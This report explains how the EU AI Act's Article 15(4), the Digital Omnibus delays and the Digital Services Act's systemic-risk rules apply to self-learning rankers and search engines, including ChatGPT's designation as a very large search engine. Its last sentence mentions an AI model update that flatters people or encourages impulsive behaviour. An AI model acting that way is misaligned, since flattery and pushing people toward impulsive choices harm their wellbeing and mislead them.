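Article 15(4) of the European Union's *AI Act* covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make systems more robust.

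These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed their start for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act probably won't cover an ordinary search engine. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement among the high-risk areas, but not general web search. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk use. If such software learned from which applicants recruiters clicked, it could have the same feedback loop as a search engine, and the article would cover it.

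Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will also be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A system that only adjusts its own weights might keep the same design and so remain exempt while its results drift.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) imposes extra rules on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing came under these rules in April 2023, according to PPC Land's *systemic risk* page. Their operators must assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026)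 explains.

The Omnibus makes these assessments, measures and audits the first means of examining AI in very large search engines. The EU's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

The Digital Services Act covers a feedback loop only if the loop contributes to one of the kinds of harm the Act addresses. A loop that kept false voting instructions at the top of the results could qualify because it could threaten an election, while one that kept a mediocre currency converter there probably would not. Slow drift may also escape the assessment required before a new feature, because it can happen without anyone launching anything. The yearly assessment is then the main chance to catch it, and a ranker can change a lot in a year.

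Public reporting may reveal little about how well the assessments work. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first annual overview as largely a descriptive compilation without the risk-based approach the law calls for.

The same rules will soon apply to an AI assistant. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI will need a yearly outside audit and must give approved researchers access to data. Fines for violations can reach 6% of global revenue. The risks OpenAI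 must assess include harm to users' mental wellbeing, which could cover another update that flatters people or encourages impulsive behaviour.
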